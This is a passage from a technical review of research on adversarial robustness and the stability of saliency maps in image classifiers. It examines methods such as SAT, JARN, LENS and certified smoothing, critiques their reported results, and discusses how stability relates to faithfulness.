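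Mangla and colleagues concluded that better saliency maps lead to more robust models. This reasoning is close to circular for the CIFAR-10 results, because the "better" maps mostly came from adversarially trained teachers. The strongest evidence comes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where they also tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. With SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary teacher, SAT kept 39.22% of answers correct at 1/255, compared with 33.15% for noise alone and 40.01% with an adversarially trained teacher. A suitable map can therefore add about six points over noise alone without any adversarial training, though adversarial training itself reached 45.75%.

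Using two different teachers also helped. When SAT chose at random between the maps of an adversarially trained teacher and those of a sparse one (a network with 95% of its weights set to zero), accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255 rose to 71.01%. Other pairs of teachers gave lower accuracy, and two sparse teachers together reached 60.07%, slightly lower than with noise.

Human-drawn maps avoid the problem of the teacher, but they scored only slightly higher than noise. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SAT with boxes scored 9.79% at 1/255, compared with 9.45% for noise. On the flower dataset, SAT with outlines scored 66.17%, compared with 64.56% for noise.

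### Combining saliency maps with adversarial training

PGD-SAT beat plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the perturbation budget. The more important comparison is again with adversarial training plus noise, which was 1.5 points better than PGD-SAT at 1/255 and about equal at 2/255, but 7.5 points worse at 4/255. Adding SAT to TRADES raised accuracy at 4/255 by 16.4 points, but adding noise alone raised it by 13. Plain TRADES did best at 1/255.

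The CIFAR-100 results support the maps less strongly than they first appear to. Under a 5-step attack at 2/255, PGD-SAT scored 42.2% and adversarial training with noise scored 36.1%. In the appendix, Mangla and colleagues repeated the test with a 20-step attack, and the gap almost vanished (42.13% against 41.61%). At 1/255, the 20-step attack left noise ahead, with 50.76% against 48.10%. Oddly, the noise-trained network did much better under this longer attack than under the 5-step one, where it scored only 42.67% at 1/255.

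The choice of teacher hardly mattered once training included real attacks. With ResNet-34 teachers, PGD-SAT scored 62.48% at 4/255 using an ordinary teacher's maps and 62.53% using an adversarially trained teacher's maps, although the ordinary teacher's maps had been harmful on their own. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from varying the training images rather than from the maps' content.

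Combining SAT with PGD or TRADES also shortens training if the saliency maps already exist. On Tiny ImageNet and the flower dataset, PGD-SAT and TRADES-SAT took roughly 50–70% of the time per epoch that the original methods needed, because they compute fewer attacks. PGD-SAT had its clearest advantage on the flower dataset, where the maps were outlines drawn by people and it scored 78.67%, against 73.52% for adversarial training with noise.

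### A robust teacher's maps as a guide

*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021), a later paper from Balasubramanian's group, uses the saliency maps of an adversarially trained network, the teacher, to shape what a new network, the student, is sensitive to. The student is trained in two phases, without an iterative attack on each batch. The training aims to make the student's saliency maps line up with the object, as they tend to in robust networks, and to let only changes to the object's pixels alter its answer.

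The second idea aims to limit how much an attacker can change the network's output. If the network is roughly linear, an attacker who can change every pixel by ε can reduce the correct class's lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient of that lead. If half of that sum comes from the background, a network that ignored the background would halve this maximum reduction, provided that it did not become more sensitive to the object.

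Testing such a method requires a stronger attack than a few steps of PGD. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had shown that PGD easily overestimates robustness. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of its usual loss rounds to zero when the network is very confident. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 can therefore make the attack fail without changing any of the network's answers. One of their fixes was a loss that divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 4 and 1, the ratio is (5 − 4)/(5 − 1), or 0.25, and scaling the logits does not change it.

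Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: two improved versions of PGD that set their own step size, one that searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and one that searches at random without gradients. A network fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Of 49 published networks, all but one scored lower than their makers had reported, and 13 dropped by more than 10 points. The latent-layer defence of Kumari and colleagues, which Balasubramanian co-authored, did fairly well. Its score fell from a reported 53.04% to 49.12%, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

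On CIFAR-10, the teacher-guided student correctly classified 90.63% of ordinary images, 59.59% under a 20-step PGD attack, and 54.71% under AutoAttack, both attacks using the usual budget of 8/255. The modest drop from PGD to AutoAttack is a good sign. Nobody seems to have re-tested the method independently, but AutoAttack has few settings to get wrong, so the result is more convincing than a PGD score alone.

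The teacher was already robust, so this doesn't establish that the maps created the student's robustness. When the teacher was adversarially trained on a different dataset and then trained normally on CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy under the 20-step attack fell from 59.59% to 46.60%. Much of the student's robustness therefore depends on how robust the teacher is on the same images. An accuracy of 46.60% is still substantial, but even this teacher started from adversarial training.

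A robust teacher doesn't always produce a robust student either. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces these failures to a consistent set of training images that adversarially trained networks get wrong regardless of the training method. The way the student learns from the teacher also matters.

The teacher also adds to the training time. The paper's appendix lists 6 hours for the two phases and 30 hours for adversarial training, but the 6 hours can't include training the teacher. If the teacher takes the usual 30 hours, the total is about 36 hours, or 20% more than adversarial training alone. The abstract and conclusion describe the training time differently, and only the abstract's figure, 10–20% more effort than adversarial training, fits this total. Someone who already has a robust teacher would save the 30 hours.

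### Whether image-like gradients are enough

Testing whether good saliency maps make a network robust requires training it to produce such maps without relying on another network that is already robust. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, with a method called JARN. A small adaptor network first converts the classifier's loss gradients so that their pixel values look more like those of an image. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the converted gradients from real images. The classifier is trained to make that task as hard as possible, so its gradients come to look like images.

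When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on JARN, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.26%. Earlier tests had made JARN look more robust. It kept 67.2% accuracy under FGSM, an attack with a single gradient step, and 15.5% under 20 steps of PGD, where an undefended network scored zero. But JARN also adds random noise to its training images, and a network trained with the noise alone scored 67.4% under FGSM and 7.48% under PGD, so the maps seemed to help only against the longer attack.

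Testing with only some of the four attacks could have missed this. JARN kept 71.43% accuracy under the random search and 58.13% under the boundary attack, but only 2.06% and 0.53% under the two improved versions of PGD. The rapid drop in accuracy in the original figures as the attack got longer, from 50.0% at 5 steps to 27.6% at 10 and 15.5% at 20, was already a warning sign.

*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* combines results from two different networks in its JARN-AT1 row. The ordinary accuracy of 84.80% belongs to JARN-AT1, but the attack results, 67.20% and 0.26% (the latter under AutoAttack), belong to plain JARN, which had an ordinary accuracy of about 94%. JARN-AT1 adds one-step adversarial training and scored 46.7% under 20-step PGD in Chan and colleagues' tests, slightly above the 45.9% of standard adversarial training.

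JARN's failure is consistent with Etmann and colleagues' inequality, which allows a model to have good alignment without being robust. For example, if a linear classifier has the score w · x − 24.9, and the weights w and the image x are both (3, 4), the gradient points in the same direction as the image. The alignment is 5, but the score is only 0.1, so the decision boundary is only 0.02 away.

*Saliency-guided training* masks part of the input during training. *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that it improved accuracy under FGSM by more than 20%, but this gain may disappear under a stronger attack. In Chan and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, an undefended network had 76.5% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under five steps of PGD.

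Ganz and colleagues ran a cleaner test by avoiding perturbed images and excluding methods that copy a robust teacher's gradients, which "implicitly rely on prior adversarial training". Their loss also ignored the size of the gradient, since shrinking gradients is already known to improve robustness. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an undefended network scored zero, the network trained on gradients from a diffusion model scored 23.97%, and an adversarially trained one scored 37.59%. Training towards one arbitrary picture of each class gave 13.50%. With the diffusion targets, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 93.61% to 78.56%.

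Aligned gradients therefore do make a network more robust, though less so than adversarial training at this budget. The gap was smaller when the attack was limited by the total Euclidean size of the change (55.39% against 60.82% for adversarial training). On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave much better results than adversarial training (43.53% against 28.30% at 4/255), possibly because adversarial training needs a lot of data. Within the method, training more strongly for aligned gradients also gave more robust networks.

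Ganz and colleagues succeeded where JARN failed, perhaps because they chose a different target. JARN's gradients, like ART's, resemble the picture itself, whereas Ganz and colleagues' targets show how the picture would have to change to look like another class. An attacker who follows such a gradient has to start drawing the other object, which takes a bigger change than adding faint noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* lends this some support by showing that the gradients of robust classifiers look similar to the directions in which diffusion models change an image to make it more realistic.

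The evidence for the reverse claim, that robustness leads to image-like gradients, depends less on one training method. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found such gradients with randomised smoothing too, which makes a classifier robust by combining its answers on many noisy copies of the image.

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks still rely on adversarial training. In 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a tracker of published results, listed a best score of 71.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255, for a network from 2023. It lists only three networks, so the actual record may be higher. Aligning gradients can make adversarial training more effective. When Ganz and colleagues added their loss to TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 43.54% to 45.78%, and ordinary accuracy rose by 1.55 points.

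## Measuring stability, and what a stable map shows

A higher stability score is a reason to trust a saliency map only if the score measures something that matters. Balasubramanian's group first tried to raise the scores further and later questioned the scores. Sarkar and colleagues had objected to ART's use of the image as a target, so they replaced that target with two penalties on the IG map.

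### Two penalties on the map itself

One penalty controls how widely a map spreads its scores. It rescales the IG map of a class into a distribution p, whose values are positive and sum to 1, and compares p with the uniform distribution u, which gives every pixel the same value. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

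KL(u ‖ p_rival) − KL(u ‖ p_true)

Lowering this quantity spreads the rival class's map evenly over the picture and concentrates the true class's map on a few pixels. The reasoning is that an object usually fills only part of a picture. This reasoning suits a photograph of a single flower better than one of a beach, which a network might sensibly recognise from the whole scene.

The other penalty limits how far an attack can change the map. Let Aᵢ be the score of pixel i on the original image and Δᵢ the change in that score on the attacked image. The pixel adds |Δᵢ| to the penalty if Δᵢ and Aᵢ have opposite signs, and |AᵢΔᵢ| if they have the same sign. A rise of 0.1 adds 0.05 for a pixel with a score of 0.5, but only 0.002 for a pixel with a score of 0.02. Sarkar and colleagues justified this weighting by arguing that changes to important pixels do more harm. But a fall of 0.1 adds 0.1 for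 either pixel, even though important pixels drop out of the top k when their scores fall.

On the flower dataset, the new method's network kept 95.50% of its top pixels under attack, compared with 79.84% for ART. On traffic signs the two methods were nearly equal on this measure (92.14% against 91.96%), but Kendall's tau was higher with the new method (0.95 against 0.89). The new method was also far more accurate than ART under PGD on the flowers (74.26% against 33.08%), though about three points less accurate on unattacked images. In tests on three datasets with smaller networks, either penalty alone gave roughly half to three quarters of the combined gain in top-k intersection over Chen and colleagues' method.

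The 16-point lead on the flowers may partly depend on how each group summarised its results. Sarkar and colleagues report medians over the test images. They say ART's published scores on another ranking measure are also medians, so its top-k scores probably are too, though they don't say so. A median can be much higher than an average. If 60% of images keep 95% of their top pixels and the rest keep 50%, the median is 95% but the average is 77%.

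They also asked ten people to choose which of three maps was truest to the object in the picture. Participants chose the new method's map 70% of the time on flowers, 50% on traffic signs and 40% on each of the two MNIST-style datasets. The other two maps came from adversarial training and Chen and colleagues' method, so the test doesn't compare the new maps with ART's. It also measures whether a map looks right to a person, but a network can reach its answer in a way that looks wrong.

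### Allowing pixels to move a little

In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023), Kamath, Mittal, Balasubramanian and colleagues argued that top-k intersection makes maps look more fragile than they are. A person would hardly notice if an important pixel's score moved to the pixel next to it, but top-k intersection counts the original pixel as lost.

As evidence, they changed every pixel by the full budget in a random direction. On Fashion-MNIST, this noise left 53.8% of the top 100 pixels in place, while an attack designed to move the map's centre of mass left 56.2%, so noise was the stronger attack by this measure. On the flower dataset, however, noise left 82% of the top pixels in place, while the attack aimed at those pixels left 18%.

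Their alternative, LENS (short for "locality-sensitive"), counts a pixel as kept if it has a match nearby. Let S be the set of top-k pixels before the attack and T the set afterwards. Let N_w(S) be every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in S, so that w = 1 gives a 3-by-3 window around each one. Then

w-LENS precision = |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k

w-LENS recall = |T ∩ N_w(S)| / k

Precision is the share of old top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels that have an old top pixel nearby. With w = 0, both equal top-k intersection. Suppose the top three pixels are far apart and each moves one place to the right. Top-k intersection is 0 because no pixel stays in the top three. But 1-LENS precision and recall are both 1, because every top pixel has a match in its 3-by-3 window. For Kendall's tau, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with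 the average over its window before they compare the rankings.

Every pixel lies in its own window, so LENS can never be lower than top-k intersection. A higher score is therefore not evidence by itself that a map is stable, and it has to be compared with the score two unrelated maps would get. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and 100 well-spaced 3 × 3 windows are just enough to cover them all. Precision would then be 100% whatever the original map looked like. If the 100 pixels were scattered at random, their windows would cover about 71% of the image.

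The table compares this chance level with the results for IG maps of ordinary networks under the attack on the top pixels. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Window | Top-k intersection | LENS precision | LENS recall | Chance level for scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 46 | 94 | 62 | 71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 × 3 | 38 | 94 | 91 | 71 |
| Flower | 5 × 5 | 18 | 51 | 41 | 79 |
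| ImageNet | 7 × 7 | 5 | 32 | 28 | 62 |

Kamath and colleagues emphasise the contrast on the first two datasets, where top-k intersection is near 40% and LENS precision is above 90%. On Fashion-MNIST, recall is also high, so the attack probably moved most of the top pixels only slightly. But on MNIST, 38% of the new top pixels were not near an old one. One likely reason is that IG gives a black pixel a score of zero, and an attack that lightens the background can give such pixels a nonzero score. If the new top pixels are scattered over the background, their windows cover more of the image, which raises precision even though the map has become worse.

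The paper reports no chance level of this kind. Its closest substitute is a set of tests with smaller values of k, where the windows cover less of the image. In networks trained for robustness, LENS still exceeded 70–80% with few pixels, so chance doesn't explain all of the agreement.

On larger images, LENS scores mostly confirm that attacks work. Even when a pixel may move three places in any direction, only about 30% of the top pixels on ImageNet had a match. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that saliency maps appear fragile because the measures are fragile. The true stability may be lower still, because the attacks were designed to reduce top-k intersection. When Kamath and colleagues redesigned the attack to reduce LENS precision, it did less damage by both measures, and they concluded that attacking LENS may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds a better attack,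 LENS scores could overestimate stability, just as weak attacks lead to overestimates of adversarial robustness.

They also proposed a variant that spreads out the top pixels, because an attack can more easily displace pixels that are bunched together. It picks the highest-scoring pixel, rules out the window around it, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has k of them. This doesn't always find the spaced-out set with the highest total score, although they state that it does. If three neighbouring pixels score 2, 3 and 2 and all others score 0, the procedure picks the middle one and then a zero, for a total of 3, while the two outer pixels would give 4.

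A bigger problem is that spacing out the pixels also spaces out their windows. If the procedure ran until it had no pixels left to pick, every pixel would lie in some window, and any two maps would score 100%. The flower tests come close to this, since 1,000 windows of 5 by 5 could hold 25,000 pixels and a flower image has only 16,384. With the spaced-out pixels, precision under attack rose from 51% to 96%, but two unrelated maps might score almost as high.

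Kamath and colleagues tested their measure, LENS, against human judgement by showing people a flower with two maps, one from the original image and one from a perturbed version. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-k intersection. But they counted an answer for top-k intersection only if the person said that the original map alone explained the image well. Someone who said that both maps explained the image but were dissimilar counted as agreeing with LENS, despite having noticed the change. Agreement also did not rise with the LENS score, since it was 70% where 3-LENS precision was 0.93 and 81% where precision was 0.52.

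### Adversarial training on larger datasets

The same paper reports that adversarial training makes saliency maps more stable on small datasets, but that this advantage disappears on larger ones. If so, much of the earlier evidence for robust training would not apply to realistic photographs. However, the ImageNet results come from adding random noise to about 500 images, not from an attribution attack. The table gives top-k intersection under noise, in percent. DeepLIFT and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) each use their own rules to pass scores backwards through the network.

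| Images | Map | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Input gradient | 65.48 | 44.56 |
| | IG | 69.78 | 67.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Input gradient | 52.16 | 60.36 |
| | IG | 62.79 | 71.03 |
| ImageNet | Input gradient | 38.25 | 17.25 |
| | IG | 26.38 | 19.47 |
| | LRP | 10.27 | 23.74 |
| | DeepLIFT | 29.07 | 55.72 |

On ImageNet, ordinary training gave more stable input gradients and IG maps than adversarial training, but much less stable DeepLIFT and LRP maps. With 3-LENS recall, the two training methods were nearly equal for IG (71% against 73%).

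Ordinary training also did better on MNIST, the simplest of these datasets, so dataset size may not be the cause. In a separate MNIST test on IG maps, ordinary training again did better under noise (74% against 69%), but adversarial training did better under the attack on the top pixels (54% against 46%). The ImageNet result may therefore be due more to the use of noise than to the size of the dataset. Settling this would require an attribution attack on an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

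### Stability and faithfulness

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its answer. Even a perfect measure of stability would not show this, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable without explaining any of the model's answers.

A faithful map can also be unstable, as Ghorbani and colleagues argued. For example, suppose a model has two inputs and the output f = max(x₁, x₂). At (1, 0.99) the output depends only on x₁, so the input gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) it depends only on x₂, so the gradient is (0, 1). IG gives the same two maps. Both maps are correct, but they credit entirely different inputs, even though the two points are almost identical and the output is 1 at both.

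Balasubramanian and his co-authors tend to treat stability as part of trustworthiness. Sarkar and colleagues call similar explanations for similar images "one aspect of genuineness of a model", and write that defending against attribution attacks makes models more faithful to their users. Kamath and colleagues argue that a model's explanation of a COVID-19 risk prediction should not change much when the chest X-ray changes imperceptibly. This is a reasonable demand to make of the model, but a map that meets it could still be wrong.

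Training for stability also changes the model being explained. A hospital that wants to know why its current network flagged a scan can't be certain that a retrained network has the same reasons, even if both flag it. Sarkar and colleagues compared their maps with those of an ordinarily trained network and found a rank correlation of 0.90 on flower images, higher than for the other robust methods they tested. They took this as a sign of quality, but the two networks have different weights and may work differently, so faithful maps of the two need not look alike. This objection matters less if the hospital switches to the retrained network.

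Another complaint is that the usual tests check only whether the model's answer stays the same. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, point out that the model's output may change considerably even when its answer doesn't, so perhaps the map should change too. They count two images as similar only if the images are close and the logits of the predicted class differ by at most δ. They produce such images with a separate image generator for each original, and their stability score is the average distance between the images' maps. The score ranked saliency methods in the same order on well-trained and badly trained networks, while an older measure's ranking changed.

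This separates the saliency method from the quality of the network better than earlier tests did, but the definition of similar outputs is loose. The examples they show use a δ of 5. If the predicted class's logit falls by 5 and the other logits stay fixed, its odds against any other class fall by a factor of about 148. A stricter δ would not solve the problem in the max example, where the outputs are identical.

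Kiourti and colleagues also measured faithfulness directly, by blanking out random sets of pixels and checking whether the fall in the logit matched the total score of those pixels. SmoothGrad, the noise-averaging method, came last on this test despite coming second for stability, while IG did well but was among the less stable methods. IG may have an advantage on this test because it satisfies completeness.

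### Guarantees from smoothing

Averaging is also the basis of an attempt to guarantee stability. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average a map over all points in a ball of radius r around the image. An attack moves the centre of the ball, but if the old and new balls overlap, the two averages share many of the same points. For an attack of a given total size, they state that the cosine similarity between the two smoothed maps is at least

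‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M²R²)

Here h is the original smoothed map, M is the greatest possible length of an unsmoothed map, and R is the volume that lies in only one of the balls, divided by the volume of one ball.

On ImageNet, with an attack of length 0.5, the formula gave values between 0.26 and 0.30. A cosine of 0.3 allows an angle of more than 70 degrees between the maps. On MNIST, the value for an ordinary network rose from 0.30 to 0.51 as the radius grew from 0.5 to 3.5.

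The formula also fails for some networks. In the max example, if one ball lies where x₁ is larger, the other lies where x₂ is larger, and the two just touch, then the smoothed maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0. But ‖h‖ and M are both 1 and R is 2, so the formula gives a lower bound of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 images for each setting on MNIST and never got a cosine similarity below the predicted value, which is good experimental evidence but not a certificate.

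They also note that the similarity approaches 1 as the radius grows without limit. By then the method is averaging over almost everything, and every image gets the same map. A stability guarantee is therefore of little use without some evidence that the map still describes the image.

Moderate smoothing may do no harm. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of saliency methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing makes a map less sensitive and, under certain conditions, no less faithful. They conclude that stability and faithfulness are "not strictly opposed", and that the choice is between describing the model at one exact point and describing it on average nearby. In the max example, smoothing at (1, 0.99) gives roughly (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong about the exact point but describes its surroundings fairly.

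### The case for requiring stability

There is a good argument that stability matters even though it doesn't prove faithfulness. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that a small change to an image can produce almost any map, so whoever supplies the image can choose the explanation. An investigator could not use such a map as evidence in a dispute, however accurate the method is on unaltered images.

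Stability can also make a gradient map more informative. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, start from x′, the nearest point on the decision boundary. The direction n perpendicular to the boundary there shows which pixel changes would switch the answer. They treat n as the gradient at x′. If the gradient changes by at most λ for each unit of distance between x and x′, then

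‖n − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

So if the gradient is stable and the boundary is near, the map at x is close to the direction that would change the answer. On ImageNet, the average distance between the two fell from 8.48 in an ordinary network to 1.61 in one trained to resist changes of 8/255. Smaller gradients in the robust network could explain part of the drop. Like SAT's perturbation, this map leaves out the rival's gradient.

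The result concerns the model's actual gradient, so it doesn't extend to stable maps in general, some of which are only loosely tied to the model. Sarpong and Commey describe a check by Adebayo and colleagues that replaces a network's weights with random values. A map that explains the network should then change substantially, but maps from guided backpropagation did not. Mangla and colleagues used guided backpropagation for SAT's fine maps, so those maps may reflect the edges in the picture more than what the teacher network had learned.

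Stability tests also miss manipulation by the model's owner. LIME and SHAP are methods that explain a model by querying it on artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey also discuss, built models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on those inputs, so they look harmless under both methods. The explanation can therefore be misleading even if nobody has changed the data.

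A more direct test is to plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and see whether the map highlights it. Bastings and colleagues did this for text classifiers. The same could be done with photographs, for instance by adding a small mark to every picture of one class. Because the tester would know in advance what the map should highlight, this would avoid much of the difficulty that led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms. Neither Sarkar and colleagues nor Kamath and colleagues report such a test.
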